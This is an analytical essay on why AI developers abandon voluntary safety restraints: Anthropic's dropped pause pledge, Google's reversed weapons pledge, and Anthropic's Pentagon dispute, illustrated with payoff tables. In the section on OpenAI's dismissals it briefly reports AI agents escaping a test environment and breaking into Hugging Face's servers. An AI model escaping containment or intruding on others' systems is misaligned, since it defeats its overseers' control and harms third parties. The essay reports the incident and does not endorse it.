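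These limits prevent a full race to the bottom, because OpenAI must keep its standards above the careless rival's. But two companies with the same clause could still lower their standards in turn, each staying just above a third company without the clause. The clause might also let OpenAI win back some customers, but it is a poor deterrent because a rival that expects OpenAI to remain the more careful company has little to fear from it.

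Google DeepMind has a broader exception, though only for security. In one of its examples, quoted by METR, a dangerous model's risk is acceptable when its security measures "match or exceed" those that protect similar models. Weak security could therefore be acceptable if every developer of such models had it.

Meta's wording may have a similar effect. Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and the company could not reduce the risk. Once a rival's model enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own model no longer did so uniquely. The passages METR quotes from Microsoft and G42 have no such exception.

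| Policy | What triggers the clause | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, while seeking regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A confirmed high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must stay above the rival's |
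| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Similar models with weaker or equal security | May treat its own security as adequate |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Strong evidence that all relevant rivals are careful | Must match them, and delay if necessary |

By the end of 2025, the three developers with the best-known frameworks all had some way to relax them in response to rivals. Anthropic's 2026 clause requires the company to do more when its rivals are careful, and the sources describe no other developer that has made a similar promise.

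### Whether the pledge was ever binding

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He says a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He hoped the policies would push companies to build safeguards, give regulators practices to copy, and produce more agreement about the risks. He also notes that METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause for when careful companies slow down and careless ones do not.

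Other writing by supporters fits this account. The essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that voluntary action is not enough and that such policies are useful because they make regulation easier. Karnofsky, however, concedes that the original policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, and he wishes it had not.

He also opposes a unilateral pause under present conditions. He thinks it would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors, some of which would treat it as an opportunity rather than a warning. He therefore thinks the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma. But a rival also profits from another's restraint in a prisoner's dilemma. The situation he describes would differ only if those rivals also preferred everyone racing to everyone pausing, which would make it a deadlock for them. He hasn't named the companies he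 has in mind, so outsiders can't check whether they have that preference.

Critics reply that Anthropic's employees presented the pledge as binding. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. He asked because he believed Anthropic had already broken an assurance that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Mowshowitz also reproduces a written exchange in which someone called the conditions for a pause unclear. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked them, saying the conditions were "very clear" and quoting the sentence about pausing.

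Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that Anthropic would never move them. He adds that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation, and that people should now put less weight on them. Habryka disagrees with this defence. He argues that a commitment isn't real if a company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient, and that the employees gained by appearing to have made one because it made their work at Anthropic more acceptable to people worried about AI.

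The written record partly supports both sides. The pledge had an exception for careless rivals from the start, but in 2023 the exception was narrow and did not cover an ordinary commercial race, so a reader could reasonably take the pledge to be close to unconditional.

The two sides disagree less about what Anthropic should have done in 2026. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but he also thinks it should stop building more capable models and campaign for a pause. Mowshowitz would rather Anthropic drop the policy openly than quietly break it later. Both think a company should face consequences for breaking its word, even when it has good reason to. Mowshowitz also fears that Anthropic's reasoning will encourage those who want to race and leave others less willing to make sacrifices.

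Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they think the collective action problem is real. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the pledge and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to play down its own contribution to the risk. They value the Risk Reports, particularly because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

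They also have reservations, because Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and other companies may copy its retreat without copying its new reports. They think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if, as it says, no company can solve the problem alone. This criticism is hard to answer, since a company that blames its conduct on its rivals' incentives ought to put unusual effort into changing those incentives.

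OpenAI, at least, did not abandon its framework in response. In May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because OpenAI already had an exception it could use if rivals were careless, and by then the law required a published framework.

### What the reversal shows about the game

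Anthropic expects a lone developer to lose by pausing, which fits both a social dilemma and an assurance game. The two differ in whether a developer does better by racing than by pausing too when all its rivals have paused, and no group of developers has ever paused. Anthropic never paused under the policy either, so nobody saw how its competitors would respond.

The experience with ASL-3 suggests that the answer may differ from one safeguard to the next. Anthropic adopted those protections alone because it considered the burden reasonable, and some rivals introduced similar filters, so restraint of that kind may not need coordination. A pause of several years to build defences against state-backed thieves would be a far greater burden. A company could face a social dilemma over such a pause even if it had no difficulty adopting the ASL-3 protections.

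Statements by Anthropic and Karnofsky give some support to the view that this was an assurance game that failed for lack of evidence about rivals. Anthropic says that it would match careful rivals if it could be sure of them, and Karnofsky says he would not want it to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. These are the preferences of a player in an assurance game, but they are easy to state when the conditions seem unlikely to be met. And if Karnofsky is right that some companies would exploit a pause, better evidence about them would only confirm that Anthropic should not wait. Risk Reports from every developer would help settle the question, as would a concrete offer to pause together. The September 2026 call to slow down was closer to such an offer.

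The third explanation, that the penalty for breaking the promise was never large enough, has the most direct evidence. Anthropic could change the policy with its board's approval, and it had loosened parts of it before. It withdrew the pledge to pause before a pause could do it any harm. The critics' anger was a real penalty, but Anthropic judged it a smaller burden than being held to the higher safety levels. No regulator, insurer or contract partner was ready to impose a further penalty, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was for American nuclear plants.

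The pledge still had some effect. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse without it, because so many teams had to cooperate and the policy gave them a common requirement. Fear of embarrassment was apparently enough to make the company spend money and staff time on safeguards, but not enough to keep open the possibility of stopping altogether.

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge so easily that the pledge would probably have failed in either a social dilemma or an assurance game. In a social dilemma, Anthropic would have had reason to abandon it whatever its rivals did. In an assurance game, the rivals would have had to believe that Anthropic would still be restraining itself when it was their turn to do so, and the policy gave them little reason to believe that.

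## Google's weapons pledge and the market for talent

Critics could embarrass Anthropic for dropping its pledge to pause, but they could do little else. Employees can apply more pressure, because a developer that loses scarce researchers to a more careful rival may fall behind. Google's staff forced the company out of a military project in 2018, and Google then promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in 2025 and signed a broad contract with the Pentagon in 2026, despite new protests.

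### The protest over Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects and people in drone footage. Many Google employees first heard in late February 2018 that their company was working on it. By May, nearly 4,000 had signed an internal petition and about a dozen were resigning, according to Gizmodo (2018). They wanted Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against military work.

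Silicon UK's *Google Staff Quit Over Military Drone Project* also quotes the protesters' warning that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". One person who resigned told Gizmodo that they could no longer recommend Google to anyone in good faith. A company of Google's size can easily replace a dozen people, but it may lose many more recruits if its own staff stop recommending it.

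Google first defended the project, telling employees that it was supplying only open-source software, which the military could use without Google's help. Within weeks, though, it said it would not renew the contract. Staff pressure was probably the main reason, but it is hard to say whether executives feared bad publicity, a long internal fight or the loss of researchers.

### The pledge and its removal

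In June 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. In them, Google ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The company said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

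Even with these exceptions, the pledge meant giving up potential business. Google had been a leading contender for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, but dropped its bid later that year.

There is little sign that rivals matched the pledge. In April 2018, the Tech Workers Coalition had asked Google, Amazon and IBM to refuse to work with the Pentagon. Amazon later agreed to let the military use its AI for any lawful purpose. The clearest parallel is Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to accept such terms, but by then Google had abandoned its pledge.

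Google therefore kept its pledge for more than six and a half years while few other companies did the same. This suggests a flat reward, as in variation (c) of the six-developer example, because Google's employees valued the pledge whatever Amazon or IBM did. A practice that depends on a flat reward can end without any change in rivals' behaviour if the reward shrinks or the company has to give up more to maintain the practice.

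In February 2025, Google replaced the list of banned applications with a more general test. In *Responsible AI*, a post co-written by Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, Google promised to assess whether the benefits of each project substantially outweighed its risks and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Fortune noted in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

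Google gave several reasons for revising its principles. AI had become a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and governments and industry bodies had published common standards. Google also thought democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, and it wanted companies and governments with democratic values to build AI together, including for national security.

Google's argument about competition resembles the one Anthropic made a year later for dropping its pause. But Anthropic promised to match rivals that it could confirm were careful, whereas Google's post contains no offer to restore the ban if others adopted one. Google's stated reasons therefore don't show whether it would prefer joint restraint to every developer working on weapons.

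The resignations that drew press attention came after the Pentagon contract in 2026, not in February 2025, possibly because the contract changed people's work and the new wording did not. Some people may have left more quietly. In October 2026, a DeepMind employee told the BBC that many colleagues who felt strongly about the company's changed ethical position had left, but gave no number.

### Why the 2026 protest failed

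In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Such deals were worth up to $200 million each, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the US government named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks.

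Google's contract with the Pentagon states that the company's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants.

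The 2018 pledge might not have prevented this contract, because Gemini is a general-purpose model and nobody could say that its principal purpose is to injure people. Employees would have had a stronger case that Google was breaking its word, but the company could have replied that it was not designing a weapon.

Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reported that more than 600 employees had asked Pichai in a letter to refuse classified work. By early May, the letter had about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the number on the Maven petition. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so.

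Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, gave Beatrice Nolan several reasons why staff had lost influence. Layoffs had weakened their bargaining position, and companies hoped AI might even replace engineers. Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the contract because Google had never clearly told them.

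Employees considering a protest are in something like an assurance game themselves. Someone who objects alone risks their career, but thousands who object together are hard to punish. Closing mailing lists has the opposite effect to the poll in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, because it stops employees from seeing how many of their coworkers agree with them.

Restraint had also become riskier for Google. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms, so Google could expect a penalty if it refused too. Because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted such terms, a Google researcher who objected had few other large AI companies to move to.

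DeepMind's British staff tried to strengthen their position by forming what would be the first union at a frontier developer (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). A union could make objecting less risky because members would act together, but Google kept the contract.

### Who left Google, and why

Several people resigned over the military work. One, a Google director, said management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), quoting the BBC, reports that DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch left in October because he thought Google had too little oversight of military uses. Google replied that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process and protects staff from retaliation for raising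 concerns.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind later that month over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her farewell letter, which called racing to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea". That objection would apply to Anthropic as well, so a resignation like hers deprives the employer of a researcher without helping a more careful competitor.

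The most prominent departures are poor evidence that Google lost talent because it dropped its pledge. In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, and the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left on the same day. Fortune (2026) attributed the turmoil at DeepMind to stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout. Dean and three colleagues founded a startup in which Google is investing, according to ZURB, so this does not look like a break over ethics. The Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic, but the move alone does not show whether his reason was safety, money or the work.

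Google may also replace employees who object with people who don't. An employee told the BBC that many motivated staff could leave, but that a pipeline of people early in their careers could fill their jobs. "It could be a changing of the guard," the employee said. If so, fewer employees would remain to protest as objectors resign.

### Amodei's recruiting argument

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks recruitment can push the whole industry towards better practice. In his account of the race to the top in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks those who accept for this reason to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail," he writes, once a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested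 in X.

This evidence is first-hand, but Amodei has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He makes the argument without naming a practice or a company that copied one, and he gives no figures. A rival may also take an interest in a practice but decide that it would lose too much by adopting it. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, one of its best-known acts of restraint, did not stop OpenAI, xAI and Google from signing.

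The candidates' explanations may not be reliable either. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that people who want a job at Anthropic will cite a particular issue to show that they fit its culture, which would mislead rivals about how much that issue matters to recruits. He still thinks the dynamic usually has good effects.

A false impression could still lead a rival to adopt a practice, but the rival might not keep it. A company that adopts the practice can check whether more candidates accept its offers. If they don't, it has little reason to continue, especially if the practice is expensive. Candidates' choices between offers are therefore better evidence than what they say when they decline one.

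Amodei also says the race to the top works better for the leading company, while admitting that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that this sets off two races, one towards better safety practice and one towards superintelligence. Amodei grants that a company can influence others from behind, so the recruiting argument alone does not justify trying to lead.

### When recruitment can tip an industry

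A careful employer's recruiting advantage can grow or shrink as rivals copy a practice, depending partly on how many people it can hire. Suppose that six developers each employ ten researchers who would rather work for a careful company. If careful developers can hire without limit, the first to adopt the practice gets all 60. Once three have adopted it, they get 20 each, and once all six have, each is back to ten.

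Suppose instead that each careful developer has room for only six extra researchers. The first adopter then gains just six, so its rivals lose few. As more developers adopt the practice, the researchers have more places to go, and the remaining careless companies lose staff faster. The next table shows how many more of these researchers a developer would employ if it adopted the practice than if it did not.

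| Number of other careful developers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited hiring | 50 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Room for six extra each | 6 | 7.2 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 10 |

If the practice hurts a developer as much as losing eight researchers would, all six developers will adopt it when hiring is unlimited. Each ends up with the ten researchers it started with and also bears the burden of the practice, so competition leaves the companies worse off while the public benefits. When hiring is limited, the first two adopters lose by moving early but everyone after them gains, so a commitment from two developers could lead the other four to adopt the practice.

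If a more burdensome practice sets a developer back as much as losing 18 researchers would, adoption stops at three developers when hiring is unlimited and never starts when hiring is limited. Amodei's mechanism is therefore most convincing for practices that burden developers fairly little, such as publishing safety research, and much less convincing for a long pause.

Rivals can also weaken this effect by raising pay. Suppose 500 researchers would each give up $100,000 a year to work for a company without military contracts. A rival with such contracts could keep them by paying each of them $100,000 more, for a total of $50 million a year. A $200 million contract would cover those raises for four years. It is therefore hard for a developer to sustain restraint through recruitment alone if restraint costs it more than the raises would cost its rivals, unless researchers refuse the work at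 any salary.

Measuring the effect would require knowing which offers candidates turned down, what each company would have paid them, and whether their choices changed after a rival adopted the practice. Developers have some of these records, and Anthropic could strengthen Amodei's case by publishing its own. A count of moves between companies would be less useful, because a researcher may leave for safety reasons, better pay, or more computing power.

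Even if recruitment rewards the careful company, the movement of staff can weaken restraint elsewhere. Once Skyrms's deer hunters had found one another, others copied them. But a developer whose most troublesome critics have left for a careful rival has less reason to copy that rival, especially if it can replace them with equally skilled people who complain less. It would also have fewer people left to argue for restraint. Researchers who care about safety may therefore have more influence if some of them stay at careless companies, provided they can speak up without losing their jobs.

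### OpenAI's dismissals

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely researchers can do that. On 9 October, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. A week earlier, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had cited reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

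Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job.

Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI denies this and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

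The public evidence does not show who is right. A developer has good reason to protect its secrets, and a researcher who shares them without permission may deserve dismissal whatever the motive. But OpenAI did not say publicly what the three had disclosed or which rules they had broken, so outsiders cannot judge whether the rules were reasonable or whether the company applied them fairly.

The case matters for restraint because developers can learn what their rivals are doing partly through researchers who work with outside evaluators and other companies. The three wrote that communications about their dismissal had made people at OpenAI less willing to disagree openly. If their former colleagues are unsure what they may share, they may tell METR less even when OpenAI wants them to cooperate.

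## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the role of customers

Like employees, customers can reward a developer for restraint, but they can also punish it. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon stopped doing business with the company and labelled it a risk to national security, while rival developers accepted the terms Anthropic had rejected.

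### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's usage policy for military work had always included the two limits, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon still gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

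That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include such a clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, although such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He objected to mass surveillance because the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a promise to stay within the law would not prevent it from using AI to combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

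Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military wanted neither use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, according to DW. Publicly, both sides opposed the same two uses but disagreed about whether a supplier should be able to forbid them.

The Pentagon had an arguable case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time when they wanted an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

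These are good reasons to buy from another provider. Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon was free to do that, and Amodei offered to help with the move, but the Pentagon did not simply switch providers.

### The penalties and the court rulings

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to address sabotage and spying, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

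Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its offices and contractors 180 days to stop using Claude in military work. But the negotiations had not quite ended. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here".

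Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court, and on 27 August she decided most of the claims in Anthropic's favour. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. She also found that Anthropic could not access or alter a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

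A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. That designation rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk, which the majority read as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails, whatever their motive. The majority answered Anthropic's argument about access by saying that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered intentional subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

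Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic cannot supply the Pentagon directly or through contractors, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

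### What refusal cost Anthropic

The contract was small for Anthropic. It was worth $200 million over two years, and $100 million a year was less than 1% of the company's annual revenue, which Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) put at $14 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* found that the Pentagon had paid only $2 million of it. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that Hegseth had since cancelled the contract.

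Anthropic's executives said in court filings in March that the potential losses were much larger. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* gives several of their estimates.

| Date | Loss or gain | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Cancelled Pentagon agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | Existing and expected Pentagon contracts, which executives expected to lose at once | More than $150 million a year | The Standard |
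| March 2026 | Public-sector revenue at risk if defence contractors cut ties | More than $500 million a year | The Standard |
| March 2026 | Worried enquiries from business customers | More than 100 customers | Judge Lin's order |
| 2026 | Forecast loss of revenue if all the measures before Lin took effect | "Multiple billions of dollars" | Judge Lin's order |
| Early 2026 | Praise from technology workers and some chief executives | No figure | Bloomberg Government |
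| By August 2026 | Higher company valuation | No figure | Judge Lin's order |

The rows overlap, so they cannot be added up. Most of the losses are also forecasts. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has already cost it billions in lost business. In Lin's case, however, the company said it would lose the billions if her court lifted its protection. Anthropic had a legal reason to stress the harm, and the government had a reason to play it down.

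At least one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. The boycott order could have caused many more such losses. Axios reported that eight of the ten biggest American companies used Claude, and any of them that also sold to the Pentagon would have had to choose between the two. Hegseth's order put pressure on a company that practised restraint, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rule put pressure on countries that refused it. Amodei tried to reassure customers by saying that the law behind one of the designations was too narrow to affect unrelated business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*.

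The gains from refusing are harder to measure. The government cited Anthropic's higher valuation as evidence that the company had not suffered. Lin replied that her March injunction had held off the harm. The higher valuation is also weak evidence that refusing helped the company, because investors were valuing a business that was growing fast anyway. Anthropic's annualised revenue from public-sector customers quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, before the public break.

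Sympathetic consumers could in principle make up for a lost contract, but only if they kept paying. Replacing $150 million in revenue would take 625,000 extra subscribers paying $20 a month for a full year, or 2.5 million if they cancelled after three months. An app's download ranking is weak evidence of lasting revenue, because it reflects a few days of installations, many of them by people who never pay. A better test would be whether people who subscribed during the dispute were as likely to still be paying after six months as people who joined at other times.

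By October, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, it was warning investors about the dispute. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company listed the Pentagon among its risk factors. Anthropic also warned that its position on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the company also listed lost revenue and damage to its reputation. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings do not show how much Anthropic expected to lose.

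Amodei says Anthropic also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If so, that restraint may have cost more than the Pentagon agreement was worth, but it gave the government, a powerful customer, no reason to punish the company.

### Whether refusal became easier for the next company

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just won a customer that Anthropic had lost. xAI and Google also accepted terms that allowed any lawful use. Google's contract mentions Anthropic's two limits, but only in wording that lawyers consider non-binding.

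These companies may not have been reacting to Anthropic, since Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier and they would have faced the same demand if Anthropic had said yes. But Anthropic's refusal changed, in at least two ways, what they stood to gain or lose by refusing too.

First, each refusal leaves more business for the companies that accept. Suppose six developers could share military work worth 12, split equally among those that accept the buyer's terms. Refusing earns a company 3.5 in goodwill from staff and other customers, however many others refuse. A company that refuses gives up work worth 2 if nobody else refuses, and the entire 12 if the other five do.

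Second, refusals can make punishment less likely. A government that blacklists one developer can buy from the other five, but if it blacklisted all six, it would have no advanced AI. Suppose the expected punishment is 10 for a lone refuser and falls by 2 for each additional company that refuses. The next table shows the payoff gap for refusing. In the last row, developers have no spare capacity, so a company that accepts cannot take on more than its original share of 2.

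| Number of other refusers (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer can switch, no punishment | +1.5 | +1.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −8.5 |
| Buyer can switch and punish | −8.5 | −6.9 | −5.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −8.5 |
| Buyer can punish but not switch | −8.5 | −6.5 | −4.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

Without punishment, three of the six companies refuse and the other three accept, as in a partial-adoption game. Punishment removes any company's incentive to refuse, however many others do. Refusal by all six becomes stable only if the buyer cannot move its business to a company that accepts, and even then a company gains by refusing only when all the others already have.

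The Pentagon could switch vendors, though perhaps with some loss. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told Anthropic that he had many other vendors that had never raised its concerns. A senior official told Axios that competing models "are just behind". The Pentagon could also punish a vendor that refused its demands, and its treatment of Anthropic made that threat credible. Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. The case therefore looks most like the second row. If the full appeals court sides with Anthropic, the threat of punishment will weaken, but the Pentagon will still be able to switch.

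Whether the next company would be safer refusing quietly depends on which court is right about the reason for the punishment. If Lin is right that officials were punishing public criticism, a quiet refusal would carry less risk, but it would earn little credit from customers, and rivals might never learn of it. If the appeals court is right that the contract term was decisive, a quiet refusal could be as dangerous as a public one.

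Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. In Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. This support may have encouraged Anthropic, but it did not stop OpenAI or Google from taking the contracts.

Anthropic's stand may still have influenced what its rivals signed, because it made the two uses a public issue and gave other developers a reason to mention them in their contracts and announcements. A clause that does not bind the buyer is mostly symbolic, but employees or members of Congress could cite it if the military later did what it said it had no interest in doing.

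### Safety for the customer and safety for strangers

Anthropic's two limits protect different people. An unreliable weapon can kill the soldiers who use it, so the Pentagon has its own reasons to want reliability. Limits on mass surveillance mostly protect people who have no say in the contract. Customers will often pay for safety that benefits them, but they have much less reason to pay for safety that protects others, and may pay to avoid it.

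Safeguards meant for unknown users can also hinder honest customers. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to adapt the model to its needs. Such adjustments are sensible for a customer the developer can identify and trust. But a developer with millions of anonymous users cannot check each one, so some will find a less restrictive competitor more useful.

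A survey that asks people whether they would pay more for "safer AI" would therefore mix safety for the user with safety for others. Someone might pay extra for a model that gives more accurate medical advice but nothing for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Respondents could also easily express concern for strangers without having to pay anything. An experiment in which people choose between real subscriptions, with the two kinds of safety varied separately, would be more informative.

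#### Why buyers cannot see safety

Even customers who care about safety have trouble recognising it. Models from careful and careless developers may give equally good answers for months, because serious failures are rare. Customers also cannot see much of what makes a developer careful, such as its security and internal monitoring.

The Pentagon could evaluate a model better than almost any other buyer. It and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude model before use. Yet Michael described Claude as a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other developers' models, and its case in Lin's court depended on whether it could trust Anthropic. If the Pentagon has to rely partly on trust, an ordinary business does too.

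This uncertainty discourages developers from spending money on safety. Suppose a customer would pay an extra $5 a month for a model from a developer it knew to be careful, but sees only a 20% chance that a developer's claim to be careful is true. The claim is then worth $1 a month to the customer. If being careful costs $3 a month per customer, a careful developer loses $2 a month on each customer, while a careless developer that makes the same claim gains $1.

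A trustworthy certificate could change this by assuring customers that the safeguard works, but it would not make them care more about the benefit. If a certificate raised the customer's confidence to 90%, the customer would pay $4.50 more, enough to cover the $3. But if the safeguard mainly protects strangers and the customer would pay only $1 for it even if certain that it worked, no certificate could make it profitable.

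Anthropic had already earned certificates of the first kind, which protect the customer's own information. In June 2025, Claude received authorisation for the highest levels of federal cloud security for unclassified work, which let agencies trust it with sensitive data. Neither the agencies nor the public could learn from this authorisation whether Claude could help somebody carry out a biological attack.

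#### Cheap open-weight models

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese AI models with downloadable weights. According to The Record's account of their report, companies chose these models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The report's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

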